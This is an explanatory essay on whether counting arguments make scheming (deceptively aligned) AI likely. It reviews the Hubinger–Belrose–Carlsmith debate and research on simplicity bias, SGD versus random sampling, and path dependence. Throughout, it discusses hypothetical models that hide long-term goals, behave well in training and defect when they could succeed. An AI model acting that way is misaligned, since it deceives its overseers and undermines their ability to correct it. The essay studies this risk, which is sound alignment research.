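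The calculation is valid, but small changes to its assumptions can reverse the result. One commenter pointed out that it allows only one goal that earns high reward without scheming, when there might be many, such as goals that follow the reward very closely without being exactly what the designers want. Hubinger agreed. If there are 64 such goals at 100 bits each, their combined weight is 2^(−94), and non-schemers are favoured by 2 to 1. If instead only one in 32 of the million long-term goals leads a model to scheme, the schemers' combined weight falls to 2^(−100), which is a tie. Nobody has measured a, l or b for a network, so this version of the argument is only as reliable as its estimates of goal complexity. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thought it had become a simplicity argument that no longer involved counting.

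### Whether a prior over programs describes networks

Belrose's main answer to Hubinger was that none of this applies to neural networks. SGD adjusts the parameters of a circuit whose structure, size and running time stay fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Belrose was willing to grant that a prior over all programs might favour schemers, but took that as a reason not to use one as a model of deep learning.

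Hubinger agreed that real inductive biases don't depend only on simplicity, but defended the prior as a reasonable first approximation because it correctly predicts that networks generalise. He thought the absence of overfitting is the reason schemers are likely, since scheming may be another simple strategy that accounts for a lot of data.

Generalisation is evidence for some preference for short descriptions, but it is a very coarse test. In the addition example, the short program is about 14,000 bits shorter than the stored answers. Many priors would favour the short program, including some that also favour non-schemers and some that favour neither schemers nor non-schemers. Hubinger's argument about schemers could depend on a difference of five bits, and success with addition doesn't show whether the prior is accurate to five bits.

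Turner also objected to the notation. He thought Hubinger's symbols stood for informal guesses, for instance that a network divides neatly into parts or that description length matters for SGD, and that the algebra made these guesses harder to criticise. He couldn't recall a case where formality had helped the argument for deceptive alignment rather than obscuring it or lending it "unearned credibility". Hubinger compared the formalism to a proof checker, which can catch a faulty step but can't verify the assumptions. The formalism did expose a faulty step here, because writing out the count over programs shows why the count over functions goes wrong. But the algebra adds no evidence about networks, and Turner's warning applies to anyone who cites it as if it did.

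### What is left of the hazy argument

Belrose and Pope think the parody also works against the hazy argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to overfit, so by the same reasoning overfitting should get substantial weight, but we now know that it rarely happens.

Carlsmith answered with an example in which a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others, and all we know is that Bob ate at one of them. It seems reasonable to take seriously the idea that he ate Chinese food, although nobody thinks Bob picks restaurants at random. Carlsmith accepts that the same attitude would have meant giving substantial weight to overfitting before the evidence came in, and he doesn't think that would have been a mistake. He asks critics of indifference how they would reason in such cases instead.

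Carlsmith also argues that the absence of overfitting counts against schemers only if SGD avoids overfitting by favouring some property that schemers lack. If that property is simplicity, schemers may well have it. If it is behaving consistently on old and new data, schemers have it in a sense, because they pursue the same goal throughout. Belrose and Pope's parody doesn't identify the property, so Carlsmith's reply succeeds. Another commenter added that developers choose architectures by measures such as performance on held-out data. Overfitting shows up on those measures, but a schemer can do well on them.

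Belrose and Pope offer some direct evidence. They write that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. They also say that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. A commenter replied that systems built on language models already carry out long chains of reasoning, and that a different prompt can change their behaviour dramatically. The two sides also disagreed about whether experiments with planted backdoors are evidence about schemers that arise by themselves.

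Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Refuting an argument for scheming can't justify a figure that low, so support for it has to come from their direct evidence, which they describe only briefly. Matthew Barnett agreed with them that both counting arguments are weak, but thought it too early for such confidence. He was more worried that developers would reward deception by mistake, a risk that doesn't depend on a counting argument.

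The hazy argument is still a reason not to dismiss scheming before looking at the evidence. It can't support any particular probability, because "lots of ways" has no definite size until someone says what counts as one way.

That difficulty is greater for claims about all possible minds. SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI* (2026), compares them with a creationist argument that evolution couldn't have found working proteins because almost all possible proteins are useless. Evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than drawing new ones at random, and working proteins tend to resemble each other. Developers likewise start from existing systems and from data that people produced. Gyges mainly criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued that if minds can be described in a million bits, any claim of the form "some mind has this property" has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true. That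 is a good reason to think that minds with hostile goals are possible, which Gyges accepts, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce them.

In a footnote, Gyges adds that a simplicity prior concentrates most of the probability on simple programs, however large the space is. Hubinger's count already uses such a prior, so the footnote supports his mathematics rather than the count over functions. In the exchange that Byrnes joined, one defender of counting arguments claimed that any reasonable weighting of goals puts most of the weight on goals that differ from human values. If that were established, it wouldn't matter much which weighting is right, but the defender didn't work out any of the weightings.

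### Counting parameter settings

Hubinger said that his counting arguments had always been about parameter settings, not functions. Turner found this hard to reconcile with the 2022 talk, in which Hubinger had said there is essentially only one model with the designers' goal built in. Many parameter settings compute the same function. For example, reordering the 1,000 units of a hidden layer along with their connections leaves the function unchanged, and the number of possible orders has 2,568 digits. Hubinger answered that he had been simplifying for an audience. But when someone at the talk asked what he meant by the space of models, he said he usually meant either weights or functions, and that the match between them was close to one-to-one. His reply to Belrose and Pope requires the match to be far from one-to-one, since the short program is favored only because so many parameter settings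 contain it.

Reordering doesn't change the odds between functions much, because it multiplies the number of settings by about the same factor for nearly every function. Freedom that only some functions have could change the odds. A function that needs only a few of the network's weights might leave the others free to vary, much as a short program leaves room for comments.

The two sides nearly agreed on this point. Hubinger said he would be very happy to count over the actual parameter space, but that nobody understands it well enough to do it effectively, and Turner said this was basically his own position. Belrose preferred not to call it counting. Developers draw a network's starting weights from a known distribution, so we can use the probability of each setting under that distribution and don't need a principle of indifference. Some such distribution is necessary anyway, because no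 probability distribution is uniform over all the real numbers.

The quantity to calculate would then be

P(schemer | fits the data) = P(schemer and fits the data) / P(fits the data)

where each P on the right is a probability for randomly drawn starting weights. Nobody has estimated the numerator. It would take a test that recognises a schemer from its weights, as well as a way of measuring an extremely small region in a space with billions of dimensions. Belrose mentioned existing theory about the functions that very wide networks compute when their weights are random. Hubinger welcomed it as the right sort of prior, but thought it would be hard to connect such low-level facts to deception. Wentworth believes that a sound version of the counting argument could come from compression or from singular learning theory, which studies how much of parameter space has nearly the lowest possible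 loss.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, sketched a simplified model in which such a count is conceivable. The model predicts the results of each possible action as a long list of numbers, scores the list with a weighted sum, and takes the action with the highest score. The weights act as its goal, and training changes nothing else. Suppose we try random weights and keep those that earn the most reward. Weights that track reward almost perfectly will do well. So will weights that mostly reflect some long-run outcome, if the model predicts that earning reward now will protect those weights from change.

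Greenblatt thinks far more of the possible weights reflect long-run outcomes. A network is likely to compute many long-range predictions, but it needs to compute a near-perfect stand-in for reward only once. He doesn't consider the argument conclusive. It assumes a separate goal slot, a model whose predictions take account of its own goal, and tasks on which a model can do well only by reasoning explicitly about how training works. It also replaces SGD with random draws, and whether that is a fair substitute is an empirical question.

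## What functions random weights produce

Drawing weights at random works for a network small enough that we can list its output for every input, though nobody can find a language model this way. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. A ReLU activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The parameter-function map in the title takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with them.

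### Seven binary inputs

Seven binary inputs form 2^7, or 128, patterns. If we list the patterns in numerical order and write down the network's answer to each, we get a string of 128 binary digits that describes the function completely. There are 2^128 such strings, about 3.4 × 10^38, and the network can produce almost all of them. The experiment has four steps:

1. Draw every weight at random from a fixed distribution, such as a bell curve.
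2. Run the network on all 128 patterns and record the string.
3. Repeat this between ten million and ten billion times, and count how often each string appears.
4. Measure the complexity of each string by a method that ignores how often it appeared.

If random weights treated all functions alike, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same string twice. In fact some strings came up again and again. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from most to least common, the frequency of the function at rank r closely followed a formula with no adjustable constants:

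P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (88.7 r)

This gives the most common function a probability of about 1 per cent and the rarest about 3 × 10^(−41), a range of 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because a function needs a probability of around 10^(−10) to be likely to appear in ten billion draws. The formula implies that functions at least that common account for only about a fifth of all draws. The other draws produce functions that are individually too rare to measure.

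The complexity measure comes from Lempel-Ziv compression, a relative of the method behind zip files. It reads the string from one end and cuts it into phrases, each of which is the shortest run of digits that has not occurred before. For a string of 128 digits, the estimated complexity is

K̃ = log₂ 128 × (phrases read forwards + phrases read backwards) / 2

so each phrase adds seven bits. A string of all 0s or all 1s gets seven bits by definition. The function that copies its last input gives 010101…, which has three phrases (0, then 1, then a remainder that only repeats) and so gets 21 bits. A string without a pattern breaks into many more phrases.

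All the common functions had low complexity, and the highest frequency at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, consistent with Dingle and colleagues' bound. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference. Other measures of complexity, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results. None of these measures uses the network's own probabilities, so Carlsmith's worry about circularity doesn't apply.

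However, Lempel-Ziv complexity is a crude approximation of Kolmogorov complexity. The digits of π have high Lempel-Ziv complexity, although a short program can print them. On strings of this length, the measure also changes in steps of 3.5 bits, so the five-bit margin in the earlier count of schemers is less than two steps.

Networks with random weights tend to produce simple functions partly because they tend to produce functions that output mostly 0 or mostly 1, and such strings of outputs compress well. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that a perceptron, a network with no hidden layers, has this bias when its weights are random. But the bias can't fully explain why networks do better on simple functions. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on functions that output equal numbers of 0s and 1s, the networks still tended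 to generalise better on the more compressible functions.

For a larger test, they drew random weights for a four-layer image network and recorded its yes-or-no labels for 1,000 small photographs. No feasible number of draws would produce the same 1,000 labels twice, so they estimated each labelling's probability with an approximation for very wide networks. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio instead of Lempel-Ziv. This ratio is the share of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different label. Across 250 draws, labellings with a lower ratio were again more probable.

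### Weakening the preference

These experiments did not show whether the preference for simple functions is what makes networks generalise, because nobody had varied its strength and measured the effect. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did so in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, with a ten-layer network on the same seven inputs. They used tanh, an S-shaped activation function for which the preference weakens as the spread of the random weights, σ, increases.

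The network was trained on 64 of the 128 patterns and tested on the other 64. There are 2^64 functions that fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than guessing on the rest. When the target function was simple, the network generalised well with σ = 1 but did much worse on the test half with σ = 8, although it fitted the training half perfectly in both cases. Both versions did badly on very complex targets.

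Yet the σ = 8 network has an enormous preference for simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it makes the simplest ones about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. The average is only 2^(−128), though, so each of those simple functions still has a probability of about 3 × 10^(−14). Meanwhile the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If an individual function has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), where α measures the strength of the preference, all the functions at complexity K together have

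P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1 − α)K)

When α is 1, the two factors cancel, so every level of complexity is equally probable. When α is 0.9, functions of 120 bits are together 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable as functions of 20 bits, although each 20-bit function is 2^90 times as probable as each 120-bit one. Mingard and colleagues found that P(K) was nearly flat at σ = 1 and rose steeply with complexity at σ = 8.

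The maps that Dingle and colleagues studied had slopes between 0.13 and 0.60, but an ordinary network on a small domain comes close to the simplicity prior's full factor of two per bit. This is the best evidence so far for converting bits into odds. However, the preference for simplicity is between individual functions. There are so many complex functions that a random draw from the σ = 1 network is about as likely to be complex as simple. A small error in α can therefore reverse the conclusion about a whole class of models, such as schemers.

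Mingard and colleagues also separated the effect of the network from the effect of the data. The prior P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f. The likelihood is the probability that f fits the training set, which is 1 or 0 for any particular set. Averaged over random training sets S of m examples, a function that is wrong on a fraction ε of the patterns fits with probability (1 − ε)^m, which gives approximately

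P(f | S) ∝ P(f) × (1 − ε)^m

A function that is wrong on 16 of the 128 patterns has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of matching all 64 random examples, a loss of 12.3 bits. A function that is wrong on one pattern loses only 0.7 bits. The prior therefore has the most influence among functions that fit the data almost equally well, and the translator and simulator are meant to be such a pair.

They could not apply this formula to every function, so for each level of complexity they averaged the likelihood over the five functions with the lowest error and multiplied by P(K). At both values of σ, the result was close to the distribution of complexities from 1,000 training runs. With more training examples, the learned functions clustered more tightly around the complexity of the target. The comparison tests only whether the method predicts the complexity of the learned functions, which is easier than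 predicting the functions themselves.

In another test, they discarded every function above a set complexity limit. For the learner that picks at random, the error grew steadily as they raised the limit. For the σ = 1 network, raising the limit above the target's complexity hardly changed the error, because the network seldom produced the more complex functions this allowed.

In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee and the researchers disagree sharply about how widely such results apply. The referee called the seven-input setting "extremely unrealistic" and wanted the title to restrict the claim to that network. The researchers answered that the network can represent all 2^128 functions and can easily overfit, which was the puzzle they had set out to explain, and that calculations for infinitely wide networks gave very similar results. They also ran image experiments, in which larger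 weights and more layers made random networks more complex and trained ones worse at generalising, although they couldn't calculate the likelihoods there.

Mingard and colleagues' answer is convincing on overfitting, but it doesn't help explain how a network represents honesty, since a network with seven binary inputs has no such concept. They think much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser introduces, beyond the simplicity bias of random weights.

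### Networks that don't prefer simple functions

The preference depends on how the network is built. In *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, Yang and Salman (2019) repeated the original experiment with 10,000 draws. With ReLU, one function made up more than 10 per cent of the sample. With the S-shaped activation function erf and larger weights, no function appeared more than once.

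Writing each function as a sum of terms helps explain why some random networks favour simple functions and others do not. Each term multiplies some of the inputs together, and its degree is the number of inputs it multiplies, so a term of degree zero is a constant. In a very wide ReLU network with typical settings, the constant accounts for more than 80 per cent of the variance, so a random network's output barely depends on its input. In a 32-layer erf network with large weights, all the terms that can occur have equal strength. Every odd function, meaning one whose answer flips when all its inputs flip, is then equally probable. There are 2^64 odd functions of seven inputs, some very simple and most very complex, and in this network their description lengths do not affect their probabilities.

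Yang and Salman proved in general that a higher-degree term never has more expected strength than a lower-degree one if both degrees are odd or both are even. They call this a very weak form of simplicity bias because it allows all the strengths to be equal.

Large weights have this effect because they can put a deep network into a chaotic regime, where a small difference between two inputs grows from layer to layer until similar inputs give unrelated outputs. The scale of the weights matters much less in ReLU networks.

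In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) identified which components matter by drawing random weights for many architectures and measuring the resulting functions in several ways, including Lempel-Ziv complexity.

| Lowers complexity | No effect | Raises complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activation functions | Width | Other activation functions, such as tanh and sine |
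| Small weights | Size of the constants added in each layer | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values | – | Depth |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | – | Multiplying internal values together |

The effects interact, so depth hardly matters in a ReLU network. Teney and colleagues also built an architecture with no bias toward either low-frequency functions, which vary slowly, or high-frequency functions, which vary quickly. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise. SGD could train it, but it was practically useless. They suggest that ReLU and residual connections became popular partly because real data tend to have simple patterns.

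In one experiment, the architecture determined which of two rules a network learned. Each image showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and during training both the digit and the colour predicted the label. The researchers multiplied the values entering each activation function by a constant, which changed the complexity of the functions the networks were biased towards. Networks with a small constant relied on the colour, the simpler clue. Accuracy on the digit was highest at an intermediate constant and fell at larger ones. The description lengths of the two rules in Python don't depend on the constant, so a prediction based on them would be the same for every value.

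Complexity alone also didn't determine whether a network generalized, because two networks can prefer the same level of complexity but different functions. On a modular arithmetic task, ReLU networks fitted the training data for the harder versions but failed on new examples. Networks with some other activation functions succeeded once the researchers tuned the constant, while others failed whatever its value.

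### Sensitivity in transformers

In transformers, attention, the operation that lets one position in a text draw on others, raises complexity by multiplying internal values together, while layer normalisation and residual connections lower it. Teney and colleagues drew random weights for GPT-2, an early language model, gave it one random token (a word or piece of a word) and had it generate 100 more. The sequences were fairly compressible on average over 1,000 draws, and swapping components changed their complexity much as it had in smaller networks. But each sequence shows the output for only one prompt, whereas the string in the seven-input experiment covered every possible input.

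For functions with longer inputs, researchers often instead use sensitivity, which they can estimate by sampling. On one common definition, it is the probability that flipping a random digit of a random input changes the output. A constant function has a sensitivity of 0, a function that copies one of its 20 input digits has 1/20, and a typical random function has about 1/2. Parity, which reports whether the number of 1s is odd or even, has a sensitivity of 1.

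*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared random transformers with random LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one item at a time, mostly on strings of 20 binary digits. When the weights were drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers mostly had very low sensitivity, while LSTMs did much less often. With the usual starting weights, both had low sensitivity, but that of transformers was lower. The difference persisted after training. Both networks learned the labels of 1,000 randomly labelled strings perfectly, but the transformers learned less sensitive functions.

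Bhattamishra and colleagues note that functions with low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity, but that the converse doesn't always hold. Parity, for example, is highly sensitive, but in Python it is just sum(x)%2, which is eight characters or 64 bits. Transformers struggle to learn parity on long inputs, although counting Python characters would rank it among the easiest functions for them.

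Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use the shape of parameter space to explain why transformers struggle to learn sensitive functions. A transformer can compute highly sensitive functions, but the weight settings that do so are isolated. When the inputs are long enough, a tiny change to those weights tends to give a function with much lower sensitivity. This is also a reason to expect random draws of weights to miss highly sensitive functions, however short their programs are.

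Later work has mostly broadened these results to other settings. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that the preference for low sensitivity makes transformers worse at learning Boolean functions when the inputs contain errors. *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025) extends the analysis to networks whose units communicate in pulses. Both papers study Boolean functions. Vasudeva and colleagues went beyond Boolean functions in 2025 and found that lower sensitivity is associated with greater robustness, according to the summary in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025). None of these results assigns a description length to anything a large language model has learned.

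Belrose and Pope argue that a schemer's behaviour changes too sharply to fit the biases of neural networks. But a bias towards low average sensitivity is only weak evidence against schemers that seldom defect. Suppose a function of 20 binary inputs outputs 0 for every pattern except one. Flipping a random digit of a random input changes the output about once in 524,000 times, so the function's average sensitivity is almost as low as that of a constant function. A model that behaves well except in one rare situation could have an average sensitivity just as low, however much machinery it needs to recognise that situation.

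### Translations and goals in a language model

These experiments support Hubinger's reply to the overfitting parody, at least for small networks with common architectures. The support is good for large differences, such as the 14,000 bits in the addition example, but much weaker for the 50 bits that Carlsmith allowed for a schemer's goal, because compressibility only roughly predicts which functions the networks tend to compute.

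The method can't be applied in practice to the direct translator and the human simulator because they have too many possible inputs. The seven-input network has only 128, while a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens, so nobody can write out its answers, let alone compress them. Sampling fails too, because if each model takes a trillion bits and α is 1, a random draw produces a particular one with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000,000,000).

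One could instead pick 1,000 questions, as Valle Pérez and colleagues picked 1,000 photographs, and compare the two models' answers. Lempel-Ziv would be of little use because questions have no natural order, so the compressed length would depend on how they were listed. The critical sample ratio needs only a notion of neighbouring inputs, so researchers could check how often a small change to the scene changes each model's answer. In the vault example, a small change might mean that the diamond is gone without altering what a person would say, which would make the translator more sensitive. But people also react to details that have no bearing on the diamond, and a simulator would copy those reactions. Either way, the ratio measures how easily the answers change, and answers that rarely change might still require a long dictionary between the world model and language.

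Goals are even harder to study this way, because the parameter-function map groups networks by their outputs. If two networks pursue different goals but give the same output for every input, the experiment counts them as one function and adds their frequencies together. A schemer and an aligned model count as different functions only if they would act differently on some input. The complexity of that difference depends on when the schemer would defect and what it would do. No part of the output string corresponds to the pointer that Carlsmith limited to 50 bits.

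Developers usually train a language model on text before rewarding it for particular behaviour, so its weights are far from random by the time it could acquire a long-term goal. Goals built from concepts the model already has could therefore be probable, even if a network with random weights would need a great many bits to express them.

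## Whether gradient descent picks what random sampling would pick

Nobody trains networks by drawing random weights, so the experiments with random weights are informative about training only if SGD finds much the same functions. Suppose f is a function that fits the training set S. We need to compare two probabilities:

- P_B(f | S) is the probability of getting f if we keep drawing random weights until a draw fits S. The B stands for Bayesian, because Bayes's rule gives this probability when the prior is the distribution of random weights.
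- P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that SGD ends at f, given random starting weights and a random order of examples.

SGD adds no inductive bias of its own if it is as likely as random sampling to reach each f. If it reaches a particular f eight times as often, its own bias favours that f by three bits.

### A million training runs

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, by some of the researchers who ran the seven-input experiments, estimates both probabilities. In its main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The researchers trained it on 10,000 images, stopped as soon as it got all of them right, and recorded its answers on 100 other images, which they treated as the network's function. They repeated this a million times with new starting weights.

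Finding a random network that fits 10,000 images would take an infeasible number of draws, so they estimated P_B with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that behaves like an infinitely wide network with random weights. They also drew a million functions from the Gaussian process.

There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 images as even or odd. The same few dozen labellings accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both methods, and the two methods' probabilities for a given labelling usually agreed to within a factor of ten, or 3.3 bits. SGD's functions got 1.88 per cent of the images wrong on average, and the randomly drawn functions got 1.61 per cent wrong. The researchers also found strong correlations between the two probabilities for other architectures, for photographs of clothing and film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. The match was looser in some of these experiments,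 possibly because the usual loss for classification required a cruder approximation of P_B.

This is good evidence that the bias of random weights explains most of why such networks generalise. It is less helpful for comparing two particular models. A function needs a probability of about one in a million to turn up in a million runs, so the experiment covers a range of only about 20 bits. It can't show whether SGD would preserve Carlsmith's 50-bit gap, let alone Christiano's 9,000-bit one. In the earlier example, Hubinger's schemers were ahead by five bits, not much more than the 3.3 bits by which the two probabilities can differ here.

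The two methods also disagreed when 20 per cent of the training images had random labels. SGD's functions misclassified 13.4 per cent of the test images, compared with 5.8 per cent for randomly sampled functions. The functions that both methods found had 99.3 per cent of the probability under random sampling but 24.3 per cent under SGD. About three-quarters of the SGD runs therefore ended at functions that never appeared among the random draws.

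The researchers explain this in terms of parameter space. Each function occupies a region, which SGD reaches from some set of starting points. If one region is many orders of magnitude larger than another, SGD will probably reach it from more starting points. When the regions are closer in size, as they are with random labels, other details of training can matter more. If this explanation is right, a large difference in bits should be a more reliable guide to which function SGD finds than a small one.

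Settings that have no effect on P_B can also change what SGD finds. With one variant of SGD, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 images raised the average error from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent.

There is a theoretical reason to expect some agreement between SGD and random sampling. SGD's random batches make its path through parameter space slightly noisy. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out conditions under which this noise eventually makes SGD sample from a version of the Bayesian posterior. The steps must be small, each batch must be a small part of the data, and the noise must change slowly across parameter space.

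A network trained with a little noise can visit every valley of the loss if it has unlimited time, but this may take very long. With no noise, it stays in the first valley it settles into. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) makes this point mathematically, noting that the result can depend on whether the noise goes to zero before or after the time goes to infinity. Runs that stop at the first perfect fit have no time to visit every valley. The researchers who did the million runs therefore prefer an analogy with evolution, which tends to find common structures because it comes across them first.

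### Training by guessing

Because the Gaussian process is only an approximation, training real networks without gradients is a more direct test. In 2023, Chiang, Ni and colleagues did this by guess-and-check in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network got every training example right. This is feasible only for tiny datasets, so they used between 2 and 32 images from two classes, with a network of more than 10,000 weights. A network of that size can fit the training images and still get all 10,000 test images wrong.

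The guessed networks did about as well on the test images as networks trained by SGD. Networks found by changing one weight at a time also did about as well, and the researchers tried this search on larger datasets too. They proposed the volume hypothesis: among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that don't, so almost any method of finding a fit will find one that generalises.

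They compared only networks with similar training loss. They first rescaled the weights, since a network that already gets every label right can lower its loss just by making its weights larger. According to the slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, SGD would do "much much better" without this restriction, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem, which is that the comparison depends on the size of the starting weights. They trained 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess-and-check on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the 2023 experiment, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent on test images and guess-and-check 82.8. With the smaller starting weights that people normally use, SGD rose to 96.3 per cent and guess-and-check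 did not change.

In these ReLU networks, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant scales the outputs but doesn't change which label the network predicts, so the scale is irrelevant to guess-and-check. With SGD, if the weights are large, the loss is already close to zero when the network first classifies every training image correctly, so the gradients are tiny and training practically stops. Chiang and colleagues had compared random sampling with SGD that had barely finished fitting the data.

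Peleg and Hein also started SGD from randomly sampled networks that already fitted every training image. In almost all cases, further training made them better on test images. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that SGD just picks a typical fit, since it started at one and moved away. They found that SGD is biased toward networks with a large margin, meaning that the training images lie far from the boundary where the network's answer changes. That bias isn't part of the random-weight prior, and nobody has shown that it amounts to a bias toward short programs.

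Peleg and Hein varied the width and depth of the networks to separate the effect of architecture from that of SGD. Wider networks generalised better under SGD but not under guess-and-check, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Deeper networks generally did worse under guess-and-check and did worse or about the same under SGD, so they attribute the harm to the architecture. Chiang and colleagues had reported that networks found by guess-and-check improve with width. Peleg and Hein reproduced that trend with the original way of rescaling the loss, but it reversed when they rescaled by how sharply the network's output changes with its input.

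### More training data

Random sampling did much worse than SGD with 16 images and slightly better with 10,000. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes, all far too large for guess-and-check.

They used networks whose weights are all either 1 or −1, and the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. It flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The more settings a combination seems to have, the less likely the algorithm is to return to it. Once it visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates are accurate up to a common factor, even if the true numbers differ by many orders of magnitude. The estimates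 then give the test accuracy of most networks that fit the training data perfectly.

Across three architectures and two datasets, SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This fits the earlier result that P_B and P_SGD agreed more closely with 20,000 training images than with 1,000.

SGD need not match random sampling, even in a model trained on trillions of words. More data can make the two methods agree more closely by ruling out functions on which they would have disagreed. But the direct translator and the human simulator both fit all the training data by assumption, so more data of the same kind rules out neither.

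Theoretical results are also mixed. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified kind of network that fills in missing information about a large table of numbers. They proved that for some activation functions, guess-and-check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it is no better than ignoring the training data. With no activation function and suitably scaled weights, it gets better as the network gets deeper, until it is perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments. The result for depth is the opposite of Peleg and Hein's, which they had warned might not hold with more data.

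The most favourable theorem for random sampling is in Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*. They consider ReLU networks drawn uniformly from all those that fit the data, and suppose that a much smaller network could also explain the data. If the small network has width w and depth d, and the large one has width W and depth D, then with n training examples the error is at most about

w × d × W × D / n

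up to constants and logarithmic factors. For example, if w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product is 300,000, although the large network has about ten million weights. The proof shows that there are very many ways to build the small network into the large one, because most of the other weights can take almost any value. These free weights play the same role as the comments in the Python file in the earlier count of programs. Madhow and Wang thus prove a version of Hubinger's reply to the overfitting parody for real-valued weights. The theorem covers how well a random fit generalises to similar data, not which of two equally good fits SGD will choose.

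### High and low path dependence

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger considers how much the path training takes affects the final model. Path dependence is high if different runs can converge to very different models, and low if similar training processes converge to essentially the same simple solution regardless of what happens early on. He treats these as the ends of a continuum, and in 2022 he leaned slightly towards low path dependence. His argument that schemers have simpler goals applies to the low path dependence case.

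Low path dependence, as he defines it, means both that training runs agree with each other and that what they agree on is simple. Runs could agree on a function that random sampling would hardly ever produce. Training would then be predictable, but perhaps not from description length.

Hubinger cites two results as evidence of low path dependence. One is the match between P_B and P_SGD, and the other is grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic does badly on new problems for a long time and then settles on an exact algorithm. As evidence of high path dependence, he cites reinforcement learning, where the same set-up sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and an experiment in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019).

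McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On new examples of the same kind, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The researchers then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which use the same words but where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Accuracy on these ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, where guessing would have given 50. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, which found that the models relying on shared words and the models making some use of grammar lay in separate basins of the loss.

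Variation like this shows that the data don't determine the outcome, but it doesn't show that SGD departs from random sampling. Random draws would also vary if both kinds of model had a reasonable share of the probability. McCoy and colleagues didn't estimate how often random sampling gives each kind, which would be needed to tell the difference. If SGD did sample from a posterior here, finding both kinds in 100 runs would suggest a gap of no more than about seven bits, since odds of 100 to 1 are 6.6 bits. With a gap of thousands of bits, every run would have produced the same kind.

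Newer experiments have repeated pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) analysed 50 runs of language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Apart from a few outliers, training went much the same way whatever the starting weights and the order of the data. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-word predictions differed between runs. The runs became more alike early in training, then sharply less alike, and then slowly more alike again. This last stage was faster in larger models and never happened in smaller ones. The runs agreed more on common words than on rare ones.

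Fine-tuning results vary more between runs, though how much depends on the task and the model. When researchers fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each for *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), the test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. They estimated that on a very large test set these would fall to 0.21 and 2.08 points, because most of the smaller model's variation came from the particular test examples. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) likewise reports large differences between runs on some language tasks and tiny ones on others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark.

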